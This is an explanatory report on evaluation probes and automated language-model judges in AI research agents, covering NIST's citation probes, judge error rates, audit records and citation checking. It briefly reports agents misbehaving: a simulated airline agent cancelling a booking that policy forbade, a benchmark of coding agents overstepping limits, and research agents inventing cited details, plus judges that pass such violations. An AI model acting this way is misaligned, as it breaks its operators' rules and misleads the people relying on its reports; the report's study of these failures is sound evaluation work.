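# Evaluation probes inside AI agent workflows, and the validity of automated judges

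## What an evaluation probe is and what an automated judge does

An evaluation probe is an automated check built into the workflow of an AI agent. It tests one property of something the agent has produced (for instance, whether a source supports the sentence that cites it) and records the result. Most probes use another language model to do the testing. This makes it practical to check every sentence, but the results are only as accurate as that model's grading.

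An AI agent is a language model that plans a series of steps and uses tools, such as a search engine or a database, in a loop until it has finished a task. A research agent searches documents or the web over many steps and writes a cited report. Many research agents are several agents in a chain. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes three open-source systems in which searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the condensed text into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The paper compares this process to a game of telephone, since each rewrite can corrupt a fact or separate it from its citation. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the best of the three on this measure, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation.

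A language model, GPT-5 mini, also produced that 58.7% by comparing the sentences with their sources. It acted as a judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's output. A judge's written grading criteria are its rubric, and its structured result for one item (pass or fail, or a score, with a rationale) is the verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents judging as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item under evaluation, C is the accompanying context, and ŷ is the verdict. In a citation probe, x is a cited claim, meaning one claim paired with the source passage that the report cites for it, and C is mainly the rubric.

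Automated judging grew out of a shortage of human graders. According to You and colleagues, people were the standard for judging open-ended text, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a translation or a summary with a reference text, are fast and repeatable but work poorly when no single reference is right. A language model can follow written criteria and apply them to any number of items. In this simple form, however, it cannot look anything up, so if x and C do not contain the decisive evidence, it relies on what it learned in training. A judge given the cited passage has the evidence it needs to decide whether the passage supports a claim about a dosage, but a pass does not show that the dosage matches current prescribing information.

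Some probes need no judge. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026), for example, describes a research agent with a rule at the research stage that every web address in the output must exactly match one the system retrieved. AI researchers also use "probe" in an unrelated sense, to mean a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

### Checking during a run and after it

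Most evaluation of research agents happens after the report is finished. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark that scores a report's quality separately from the number and accuracy of its citations. The separation matters because a report can score well on quality even when some of its citations can't be verified.

An evaluator that runs after the report is finished can check the whole text, so it can catch a contradiction between two chapters or find that the report left half the question unanswered. A probe that runs halfway through can't check what comes later, and may fail a paragraph for lacking a caveat that the next one would have included.

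An evaluator can still check an agent's individual steps after it finishes, because many systems keep a transcript. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines this as the complete record of an attempt, including tool calls and intermediate results. Checking the steps can catch more failures than checking only the final output. In *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), experts graded 987 steps from agents that handled customer service, data analysis and documents, and marked 195 as failing. A judge that inspected only the final output flagged 41% of these failures. The same judge flagged 67% when it graded each step separately, but its false alarm rate rose from 8% to 15%. When the evaluation also tracked which steps depended on which, it flagged 89%, with a false alarm rate of 7%.

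Guo and colleagues point out that the 41% is partly a product of the design, because an evaluator that inspects only the last step can catch an early failure only if the failure still shows there. The models were also old by late 2026 (GPT-4o as judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as agents). The result is a good argument for examining steps, but the judge worked from recorded traces, so the result doesn't show whether anyone needs to examine them while the agent is still working.

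Live checks are useful because they can change what happens. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives an example from a simulated airline. A customer asks an agent to cancel a reservation, the airline's policy forbids the cancellation, and the agent cancels anyway. An evaluator that reads the transcript afterwards can at best report the cancellation, which is already in the database. A research agent's mistakes are usually easier to undo, because somebody can edit the report before it goes out. But by then a wrong figure in the notes may have shaped the outline, two paragraphs of argument and the summary, and correcting the one sentence that cites it doesn't fix the rest.

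Live checking takes time and money. Guo and colleagues needed about two seconds to judge each step and spent roughly two cents per trace with a small judge model. Their evaluator ran alongside the agents without making them wait, and added under 2% to response times. A probe that the agent must wait for adds more delay. Running three probes on each of 100 cited claims takes 300 judge calls, or ten minutes at two seconds per call if they run one at a time. Some of the checking also goes into errors that would never have reached a reader. Hirsch and colleagues found a mistake in 70.8% of the sentences they sampled from AI-Q's researcher component, but only 14.8% of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports began there.

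A cheaper way to correct a draft in progress is to have the writing model criticise its own work. However, *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) summarises earlier findings that small models correct themselves only when they have a strong external checker. A probe with a separate judge can provide that check if the judge is strong at the task.

### The NIST project

The approach took its present form in a 2026 project of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In March, NIST announced a webinar, *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, on tools that trace agents' decisions and verify that they are appropriate. Later that month it released code for a research agent with built-in probes, titled *Demo Codebase for agentic-research-measurement-probes*. The webinar took place on 7 April. By 1 May, when NIST created the project page *Building Evaluation Probes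 into Agentic AI*, "measurement probes" had become "evaluation probes" and the aim had narrowed to building an audit trail to show that an agent's factual claims are well grounded. An audit trail here is a machine-readable record of claims, sources, verdicts and rationales that stays with the report. On the page, NIST describes the goal as replacing "the AI said so" with "here is what the AI found, where it found it", together with how the evidence supports the conclusion.

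NIST's agent works from a fixed collection of documents, and its probes run after the agent writes each section. They put three questions to every citation:

- Faithfulness: does the source support the claim, without contradicting it?
- Completeness: does the claim represent the source's full message, including its qualifications and contrary findings?
- Sufficiency: is the source strong and broad enough evidence for the claim?

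NIST presents the project as early research. The probes can run during the agent's work or afterwards, and one of the next steps listed in the April slides is to let the agent correct the problems the probes find. The project page describes "fully characterized measurements" of how well an agent grounds its results as a long-term prospect.

### One source and three claims

An invented example shows what separates the three questions. Suppose a research agent has found this passage about a new drug:

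> In a 12-week trial of 84 adults with mild hypertension, systolic blood pressure fell by an average of 6 mmHg. Nine percent of those taking the drug stopped because of dizziness. These results suggest a benefit in mild hypertension.

Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, and mmHg (millimetres of mercury) is its unit. Now suppose that three drafts of the agent's report each cite the passage for a different claim:

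1. The wrong-number claim: "In a 12-week trial, the drug lowered systolic pressure by an average of 16 mmHg."
2. The silent claim: "In a 12-week trial of 84 adults with mild hypertension, the drug lowered systolic pressure by an average of 6 mmHg."
3. The long-term claim: "The drug is an effective long-term treatment for high blood pressure."

The claim with the wrong number fails on faithfulness, as anyone can see by comparing the two texts. The claim that omits the dropouts is accurate, so it passes on faithfulness, but it leaves out that almost one patient in ten stopped taking the drug. Whether that omission counts as a failure of completeness depends on the rubric and the report. A paragraph advising patients needs to include the dropouts, while a table of average effects may not.

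The long-term claim fails on sufficiency because it generalizes from 12 weeks to "long-term" and from 84 people with a mild condition to high blood pressure in general. It also changes "suggest" to "is". NIST's April slides put that kind of change under completeness, with the rule that "suggests" must not become "proves". A strict judge could also fail the claim on faithfulness, since nothing in the passage implies a long-term effect. NIST calls its three probes mutually exclusive, but one bad sentence can evidently fail several of them.

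### Counting a judge's mistakes

Measuring how well a judge grades requires comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are answers obtained independently of the judge, usually from people. Suppose people have checked 100 cited claims and found 80 good and 20 bad.

| | Good claims | Bad claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

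The judge agrees with the people on 88 of the 100 claims (76 + 12). Its false pass rate, the share of bad items that it accepts, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Its false fail rate, the share of good items that it rejects, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. For a probe meant to catch bad citations, the false pass rate matters more than the overall agreement.

A judge can have the same agreement rate but err by being too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, reports a judge that agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. It wrongly passed 0.9% of all answers and wrongly failed 10.8%. That is a false pass rate of about 3% among the bad answers and a false fail rate of 15% among the good ones. The judge tended to reject answers that were correct but underspecified.

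Raw agreement also flatters a judge when most items are good. One that passed all 100 claims in the table without reading them would agree with the people 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people each kept their overall pass rates but assigned passes at random. In the table, the people pass 80% of the claims and the judge passes 84%. By chance, both would pass a claim 0.80 × 0.84 = 67.2% of the time and both would fail it 0.20 × 0.16 = 3.2% of the time, so Pₑ is 0.704. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the judge that passes everything gets exactly 0. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports a median raw agreement of 0.83 between judges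 and experts across 13 studies. Raw agreement isn't corrected for chance, so a judge that passes everything would also score 0.83 if the experts passed 83% of the items.

Human annotators also disagree with each other. When Hirsch and colleagues had two annotators sort 50 sentences by type of citation error, the annotators' kappa was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. The automated method reached 0.62 against the final human labels, which is a better result than it looks when compared with a perfect score.

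Kappa has its own weakness when one kind of item is rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, the judge Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation and slightly below zero on two very rare types. If only 2 claims in 100 are bad, and a judge misses both and wrongly fails two good ones, it agrees with the human raters on 96 claims but has a kappa of −0.02. The low score is fair because the judge caught neither bad claim, but two bad claims are too few to show much about how it would do on the next twenty. Kappa should therefore be reported with the two error rates and the number of bad items.

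False-pass rates can also use different denominators. Im ran a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as a judge over 2,160 customer-service episodes and used human labels on 120 of them to estimate a "false-pass rate" of 39.9% on whether the agent had handled the task correctly. That rate is a share of all episodes, whereas this report uses the term for the share of bad episodes that the judge passes. Only about 43% of the episodes were bad, so the false-pass rate in this report's sense was about 92%. Kappa works out at roughly 0.05, which means the judge did barely better than one that passes everything.

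In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent had changed the database when the policy forbade it, as in the airline cancellation. The judge passed all 11, and still passed 10 when Im gave it the untruncated transcripts. The strongest judge in the study passed 6. With the policy document in its prompt, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct episodes.

Nothing in the small judge's behaviour would have revealed this. When asked twice about the same episode, it returned the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Its scores were reliable, meaning consistent, but not valid, because they did not measure what they were supposed to measure. A probe that passes the long-term claim a hundred times in a row might also be reliable without being valid, and an audit trail would preserve all hundred passes with their rationales. That record would not show whether the verdicts carry information about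 the report or only about the judge.

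## Where to place probes in an agent's pipeline and what to record

NIST's research agent follows the same steps in every run, which makes it easy to see where the probes fit. It starts from a research question and a collection of PDF or Markdown documents that people have chosen in advance. On its project page, NIST describes a pipeline with four steps:

1. It checks every chunk of every document for relevance to the question.
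2. It writes a report from the relevant chunks, section by section, with a footnote for each passage it cites.
3. After each section, the three probes grade every citation.
4. It adds the verdicts to the audit trail.

The April slides include part of a report that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, wrote from a single computer science textbook. One sentence defines in-memory computing and cites footnote 2, and the next cites the same footnote for the claim that the technique can cut query times from minutes to milliseconds. A passage can support the definition without supporting the speed-up, so NIST's probes grade the two citations separately. The probes return scores from 0 to 1, and the audit trail is a file in JSON, a structured text format, according to a federal contractor's account of the webinar (Buccigrossi, *A New NIST ITL Project Can Help Build Trust in Federal AI*).

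Each probe has its own rubric, so developers can add a probe without rebuilding the others. The next steps listed in the slides include probes for whole sections and an adversarial probe that would look for weaknesses in a claim.

NIST calls the system a "demonstrator" in its slides, and reports no test of the probes against human labels there, on the project page or in its catalogue record for the code. The probes' false pass and false fail rates are therefore unknown, and a report's high average score may reflect good citations or just a lenient judge.

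### What a fixed collection makes easier

In NIST's testbed, the agent reads every chunk, so there is no search step. When an agent with a search engine misses an important study, the cause may be its query, the ranking of the results or its reading of them. In the testbed, only the relevance check can lose a passage before the writing starts. The documents also stay the same, so anyone can rerun a probe later on the same passage. People chose the documents, so the probes don't have to assess whether a source is trustworthy.

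Buccigrossi overstates the case in writing that this gives the system "an absolute ground truth", in which a claim is either explicitly supported by the text or an error. The collection determines which text the judge should read, but a language model still decides whether the text supports the claim. The rule also counts a true statement as an error if the collection doesn't contain it. The probes don't cover the relevance check. If that check discards a chunk with contrary evidence, all three probes can still pass the claim, because they compare it only with the passage it cites.

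An agent on the open web can't read everything, so it has to rely on search results. Commercial search services change over time, which makes runs hard to repeat. *DeepResearchGym* (2025), a free testing environment for research agents, instead uses fixed copies of large web collections, with rankings that stay the same from run to run. However, nobody has vetted these pages as NIST's curators vetted theirs.

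Web pages also change, sit behind paywalls or load differently for different crawlers. Hirsch and colleagues avoided these problems by taking each page's text from the original run's log instead of fetching the page again. They also discarded any cited address that was missing from the log, since research agents sometimes invent addresses. A live probe can do the same if the agent saves each page it retrieves.

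### Tracing an error to the agent that made it

Comparing a finished report with its sources can show that a citation fails, but not which agent in the chain caused the failure. To find out, Hirsch and colleagues checked each agent's output against that agent's own inputs. For a given sentence, the judge copies out every passage in the inputs that supports it, and software confirms that the copied text really appears there. The method then looks for four types of error:

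- **Hallucination:** the inputs do not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the inputs support the sentence, but only with the help of text that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** cited text supports the sentence, but the agent left the citation out.
- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence has citations, but they omit a source it needs.

In one case, AI-Q's orchestrator correctly paraphrased a note on Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter but dropped the link to the letter, which left the output uncited.

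The method traces an error in the final report back to its origin, starting with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator's sentence fails the test, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and stops. If the sentence passes, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the supporting text.

All 50 sentences in the human check came from AI-Q, and a third annotator settled any disagreement between the first two. The judge exactly matched the human label on 38 sentences (76%), for a kappa of 0.62. With a sample this small, the true match rate could plausibly be between about 63% and 86%. The same judge produced the error rates in the next table, which cover 20 research questions, with up to ten sentences or snippets per component for each question.

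| Output with a mistake | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets from a single document | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner's outline | 22.0% | none | none |
| Reporter's chapter drafts | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Text drawn from a single document is mostly sound, but mistakes become common when an agent combines several documents. AI-Q's search summaries, for instance, cover all the pages returned for a query, while those of the other two systems cover one page each. But AI-Q also uses a small open-weight model for its researcher and GPT-5.2 for its orchestrator, so the 70.8% may reflect the model as much as the task. TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout, and 95% of the errors in its final reports were hallucinations.

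In AI-Q's final reports, 200 errors (84.7%) arose at the orchestrator and 35 at the researcher. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, and the rest were hallucinations. The researcher had more than twice the orchestrator's error rate but caused far fewer of the final errors, partly because many notes never reach the report and partly because the method stops at the first faulty agent it finds when tracing an error back. If a sentence repeats a false claim from a note and also loses its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% figure is good evidence that the last step needs checking, but it probably understates the harm done by bad notes.

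Some errors pass the orchestrator's check. In one run, AI-Q's researcher invented a procedure for scheduling capacity in Google's Kubernetes service, with command options that are not in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague recommendation and kept the link. That sentence passed the check because it matched the researcher's note. Only a comparison with the documentation would have exposed the problem.

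Hirsch and colleagues then tested two fixes to AI-Q separately, using 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with the source snippets those notes cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use uncited information. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. It rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the snippets and to 69.6% with the instruction, while report quality scores hardly changed.

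These gains of about five percentage points are encouraging but uncertain, because each figure has a standard error of three to four points. Citation precision, which measures whether the citations given are relevant, provides somewhat stronger evidence for the snippets. It rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, with standard errors of two to three points. Both repairs take little effort, and neither needs a probe during the run. The measurements were useful because they showed the developers what to change.

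### What each attachment point catches

A text match can confirm that a retrieved snippet appears word for word in the saved page, so a judge is needed only to decide whether the snippet leaves out necessary context. Since 94% to 96% of the snippets in the two systems tested were sound, judging every one would find few problems for the effort.

A probe on the agent's research notes can catch an invented claim before it spreads to several paragraphs. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for checking early. It examined the visible steps of six research agents on 100 questions chosen because they tend to provoke errors. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to later errors occurred in the first third of the run.

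This doesn't conflict with the 84.7% for AI-Q's orchestrator. Zhan and colleagues counted errors that had consequences at any stage, and an early error has more time to cause them. Hirsch and colleagues counted only errors that survived into the report. Zhan and colleagues also found that under 2% of planned steps rested on an earlier hallucination in every agent where they could measure this. Checking every note would therefore waste a lot of effort on text that nobody will use, so it is better to check the few notes that support the outline or a central figure.

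If the budget covers only one set of judged probes, the best place for it is the draft sections, where the claims already have citations and the agent can still change the claims. A probe that checks the draft against the original source, as NIST's probes do, catches the orchestrator's own mistakes as well as those it inherited.

**The final report.** Late edits can break a citation that passed an earlier check. MS-Agent's orchestrator edits the reporter's draft, and its finished reports sometimes cite the identifiers of internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. A simple program can catch these citations by testing whether every footnote leads to a retrieved source. A probe can check the report as a whole only at this stage.

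None of these checks is well suited to catching a bad plan. For example, someone may ask for full-time jobs and get a well-cited report on jobs of every kind. Zhan and colleagues found that the five agents whose plans they could see left between 4% and 28% of the parts of a request unaddressed. Comparing the plan with the request takes one or two judge calls and can prevent a wasted run.

### Waiting for a verdict, and checking a sample

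A blocking probe makes the agent wait for the verdict. A background probe might grade section 2 while the agent writes section 3, so the agent learns of a failure late but can easily repair it if section 3 doesn't build on the faulty claim. Blocking makes more sense when a lot of later work depends on the output, or when the next step is hard to undo, such as changing a customer's booking.

Blocking also makes false alarms more harmful. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic checks on 16 projects by research agents that write code and run experiments. Seven had defects. Free mechanical checks, such as whether each number in the report appears in the experiment logs, flagged five of the seven, though one for the wrong reason. They also flagged two of the nine sound projects, which blocking on every flag would have stopped. The best model reviewer classified all 16 projects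 correctly on its own.

Yang and colleagues conclude that only the code checks, which raised no false alarms, should block immediately, and that doubtful numbers should go to the reviewer as evidence. Sixteen projects are too few to establish an error rate, but it is sensible to treat citations the same way, stopping when a footnote points to no source but usually not when a judge doubts that the evidence is sufficient.

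Checking a sample of citations costs less than checking them all, but it is better for tracking an agent's failure rate than for catching the errors in a single report. Suppose 6 of a report's 60 citations are bad and a probe checks 15 at random. On average it will examine one or two of the bad ones, with a 16% chance of examining none, so it gives that report's reader little protection. Over 100 reports, the same plan produces 1,500 verdicts, enough to show whether a new model or prompt has changed the failure rate. Hirsch and colleagues sampled for this kind of diagnosis because checking every sentence from every agent was impractical.

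When reviewers can't check every claim, a sensible plan would always check comparisons and other claims that the conclusion depends on, and sample the rest. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) gives an invented example in which an agent reports a score of 58.1 on a mathematics test, against 52.3 for an older method, but the older score comes from a different version of the test. A reviewer with time for only one check reruns the new method, confirms the 58.1 and misses that the comparison is invalid.

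### What checking a report costs

The number of judge calls depends on how much each revision round rechecks. With n citations, p probes and two rounds that recheck r₁ and r₂ citations,

calls = p × (n + r₁ + r₂)

Running three probes on 60 citations takes 180 calls in the first pass. If the probes recheck every citation in each of two revision rounds, the total is 3 × (60 + 60 + 60) = 540 calls. If they recheck only the citations the agent changes, 15 in the first round and 5 in the second, the total is 3 × (60 + 15 + 5) = 240 calls.

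Suppose each call to the judge takes two seconds, reads 1,500 tokens (word fragments, the unit developers use to price models) and writes 200. Suppose also that the judge costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.

| | Recheck everything | Recheck only changes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge calls | 540 | 240 |
| Time, one call at a time | 18 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time, ten calls at once | 108 seconds | 48 seconds |
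| Tokens read | 810,000 | 360,000 |
| Tokens written | 108,000 | 48,000 |
| Cost | $1.35 | $0.60 |

The prices are illustrative, and a judge that reasons at length before answering could write ten times as many tokens. Full rechecking would still cost about $6, which is little for a report that somebody will rely on. Reading the collection may cost more than checking the citations. If each relevance check takes one call, a collection of 1,000 chunks needs 1,000 calls before the agent starts writing.

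An edit to one sentence can alter the meaning of its neighbour, so rechecking only the changes is slightly risky. Rechecking the whole paragraph around each change is a reasonable compromise.

### What to put in the audit record

Some evidence is much easier to save during a run than to reconstruct afterwards. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit of papers written by AI research systems. Most of its checks need only the finished paper, the code and the results, but a further check measures how many of a paper's quantitative claims trace to a matching entry in the experiment log. That check worked only for the ScientistOne system, the only one tested that linked its claims to their sources as it wrote. Rasheed and Banerjee (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue for this kind of record because, they say, a careful reader's main effort now goes into tracing which passage supports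 which sentence.

A record for one probe's verdict on one cited claim needs at least these fields:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact sentence at the time of checking, with an identifier for its place in the report |
| Passage | The exact text given to the judge, with its source and retrieval date |
| Truncation | Whether the software shortened the source, and where |
| Judge | The model and version that answered |
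| Rubric | The probe's name and the version of its instructions |
| Rationale | The judge's stated reason |
| Verdict | Pass, fail or missing, with an error code if missing |
| Action | What the agent or a person did next |

A link to the source can't replace the passage, because the page may change and the judge may have read only part of it. MS-Agent's searcher cuts pages at 50,000 characters and TrajectoryKit's at 200,000. If a limitation appears after the cut, a completeness probe working from the shortened text will pass a claim that omits it. The truncation field lets a reader find these cases.

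The version fields matter because a developer can update a model without changing its public name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, a draft standard for monitoring data, has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that answered. It also warns that stored messages are likely to contain sensitive information. The same is true of passages from private documents.

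Changing a judge's rubric can affect its scores even more than changing its model. *CARGO* (Chhabra, Patel and Medrano, 2026) describes a judging system for a technical support assistant at Dell. The usual method compares the assistant's answer with a reference answer, but the closest reference often concerns another customer's case, with a different case number and status. On 50 correct answers in a synthetic benchmark, a judge using the usual method gave an average correctness of 0.006 out of 1. With CARGO's instructions, which tell it to treat the reference as an example of the right procedure, the same model gave 0.968. Most of the improvement came from rewriting the definitions of the scores. But with the new instructions, the judge penalized only 10 of 50 answers with a faulty procedure. If the log omitted the rubric version, an auditor comparing the two sets of scores might conclude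 that the assistant had improved enormously.

The rationales helped explain what had gone wrong. In all 150 judgments of those correct answers (three for each), the old judge's rationale cited a mismatch with the reference's details. A rationale gives a person something specific to check, though it doesn't prove how the model reached its verdict.

This sample record uses the invented blood pressure trial from the previous section:

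```json
{
  "claim_id": "section3-claim7",
  "claim": "The drug is an effective long-term treatment for high blood pressure.",
  "source": "trial-report.pdf, page 4, retrieved 2026-11-18",
  "passage": "In a 12-week trial of 84 adults with mild hypertension, systolic blood pressure fell by an average of 6 mmHg. Nine percent of those taking the drug stopped because of dizziness. These results suggest a benefit in mild hypertension.",
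  "truncation": "none within passage; rest of report not shown",
  "judge": "example-judge-2026-10-01",
  "rubric": "sufficiency, version 1.3",
  "rationale": "Twelve weeks of data on mild hypertension cannot establish long-term effectiveness for high blood pressure in general.",
  "verdict": "fail",
  "error": null,
  "action": "claim narrowed; new version checked as section3-claim7b"
}
```

A revised claim gets a new record, so the earlier failure stays visible. Teams that plan to test their judge should also include fields for human labels. AutoPaper, a writing system described in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), stores independent annotations and the final human decision in the same record as the automatic checks.

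### When the judge returns nothing readable

A judge sometimes returns broken JSON, an empty reply or a paragraph with no verdict in it. Software that needs a number may then fill in a default, often zero. Suppose a faithfulness probe checks 60 citations and returns 48 passes, 6 failures and 6 unreadable replies. If the software stores the unreadable replies as failures, the pass rate is 80%. If it stores them as passes, the rate is 90%, and six unchecked citations appear to have been approved. A default of 0.5 gives a plausible but equally unfounded 85%. The accurate report is 48 passes out of 54 readable verdicts, with six missing.

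CARGO rejects unreadable and empty judge outputs instead of storing them as scores, so that silent failures don't bias its averages. It returns an error for the item and counts errors separately from completed evaluations. Chhabra and colleagues also set no limit on the length of the judge's output, because reasoning models return empty content when they reach a limit. All 7,872 judgments in their benchmark were readable after they reran 49 that had failed because of connection problems or rate limits, so the results don't show how often rejecting bad outputs matters in production. A planned comparison with expert labels has yet to appear.

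Leaving missing verdicts out of the average can still bias the score if they are more common among difficult items. A judge with a length limit is more likely to run out of room on a long, complicated passage, so the readable verdicts may come disproportionately from easy claims. The audit trail should record each failure with its error code, and the report should state the number of missing verdicts beside the score. OpenTelemetry's draft format allows this, since an evaluation record can hold an error type without a score. The software can then retry the call and, if that fails too, send the claim to a person.

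An unreadable reply also needs a different code from other non-answers. CARGO abstains when it can't find a suitable reference answer, and its judge can treat a claim as unverifiable when the available facts neither support nor contradict it. A claim left out of the sample needs its own code too, because nobody has tried to check it.

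## Checking that a cited source supports the claim

NIST's faithfulness probe counts a claim as supported if the cited passage explicitly states or clearly implies it. Before a judge can apply this test, software has to split the report into claims, match each citation to the claims it covers, fetch the source and confirm that it exists. Developers' choices at these steps can change the final score considerably, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

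### Splitting the text into claims

The simplest unit to check is the sentence. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people grade the citations of four AI search engines sentence by sentence. They point out that a sentence like "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" contains two claims, which may need different sources.

Splitting a sentence into smaller claims shows which part the source doesn't support. In the blood pressure example, the wrong-number claim says that the trial lasted 12 weeks, that the drug lowered systolic pressure, and that the average fall was 16 mmHg. The whole sentence fails, but if the three parts are judged separately, the record shows that only the number is wrong. However, smaller claims need more judge calls and can lose their meaning outside the sentence. A judge can't check "It lasted 12 weeks" until the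 software replaces "it" with the name of the trial.

The failure rate also depends on whether whole responses or individual statements are counted. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites an earlier test by Wu and colleagues, in which between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were not fully supported. The rate for the same system can be higher when whole responses are counted, because one unsupported statement is enough to make a response fail. If each of ten statements independently has a 95% chance of being supported, all ten will be supported only about 60% of the time.

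Evaluations differ on which sentences need a source. Liu and colleagues require one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a training method for research agents, uses a judge prompt that exempts introductions, transitions and summaries of claims that already have citations. Exempting more sentences usually raises the score, because it removes uncited sentences from the count.

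### Matching citations to claims

A citation at the end of a paragraph may cover the last sentence or the whole paragraph. Liu and colleagues counted only the citations inside each sentence. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, use a program that applies a closing citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Models often do use one citation for several sentences. But if the citation was meant only for the last sentence, the earlier ones will fail the check because the source was never meant to support them.

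Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark for expert reports, use a language model to do the matching. For each sentence sᵢ, the model finds the earlier sentences R(sᵢ) that it depends on, and the sentence inherits their citations:

V(sᵢ) = C(sᵢ) ∪ ⋃ C(sₖ), for every k in R(sᵢ)

C(sᵢ) is the set of citations in the sentence itself, and V(sᵢ) is the set the judge checks. V(sᵢ) can include citations from earlier sentences, so a probe can test a sentence such as "The drug therefore helps in mild hypertension", which has no footnote but relies on a cited sentence two paragraphs earlier. A mistaken match between the two sentences could give the judge the wrong source. The whole DEER evaluation, which also grades the report's quality, costs about $0.50 to $1 per report.

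The matching rule matters less for newer models. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measures the share of a model's clinical claims that have a citation within increasingly wide windows of text. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share rose from 48% with the narrowest window to 86% with the widest, but for Claude Opus 5 it was 98% with both.

### Fetching the source

The simplest checks don't need a judge. Software can confirm that the agent retrieved the page at the cited address and that the link opens, which usually means that the server returns status code 200. Many login pages and cookie notices return the same code, so the software should also check that it received an article.

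A working link is only weak evidence that a source supports the claim. For *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a test report with many deliberate errors. In that report, 98.4% of the links work, but only 18.4% of the citations support their claims.

A judge that cannot retrieve a cited source should record this under a separate label. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, instructs its judge not to count failure to obtain a source as a contradiction. Without that rule, a report that relies on paywalled medical journals could appear to have invented its evidence.

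The next choice is how much of the source to show the judge. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, divided sources into 100-word passages, partly because people can verify short passages more easily. But a short passage may omit context the judge needs, for example by referring to "the drug" without naming it. A whole document includes that context but may be too long, and if the software cuts it, the supporting sentence may be lost. A reasonable compromise is to show the passage with its surrounding paragraphs, and search the rest of the document before recording a failure.

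The model that writes the report also needs enough text from each source. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, a small model wrote cited briefs from papers it had retrieved. When it was given 1,500 characters of each paper instead of 400, the share of cited claims that the sources supported rose from 45% to 58%. Most of the gain came by 800 characters. If a model's faithfulness score is low, developers should therefore check how much of each source it receives before replacing it.

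### Asking the judge

In a typical prompt, given by Leung and colleagues, the judge must check whether the specific facts, numbers and dates appear in the source, whether they match, and whether anything contradicts them. The score is 1 if the source supports the claim, and 0 if the source contradicts it, omits it or leaves it unverifiable. In their worked example, a report describes a Taylor series, which approximates a mathematical function, as a finite sum, but the cited textbook defines it as an infinite sum. The citation passes a relevance check because the page is on the right topic, but it fails on support.

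A score of 0 can mean that the source contradicts the claim or only that the source doesn't mention it. *CompareDR* separates these cases with five verdicts: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. The distinction helps in choosing a fix, since a contradicted claim needs correcting while an unsupported one may only need a better source.

The three blood pressure claims come out as follows:

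| Claim | Does the passage state or imply it? | Does the passage contradict it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-number claim | No | Yes, the fall was 6 mmHg | Fail |
| Silent claim | Yes | No | Pass |
| Long-term claim | Only a possible benefit in mild cases | No | Fail, or partial on a graded scale |

The silent claim passes only if the judge accepts a small inference. The passage states that pressure fell during the trial, but the claim is that the drug lowered it. A very strict judge could object that the passage mentions no comparison group, so pressure might have fallen without the drug. The rubric should specify how much inference to allow, or the judge may treat similar claims differently.

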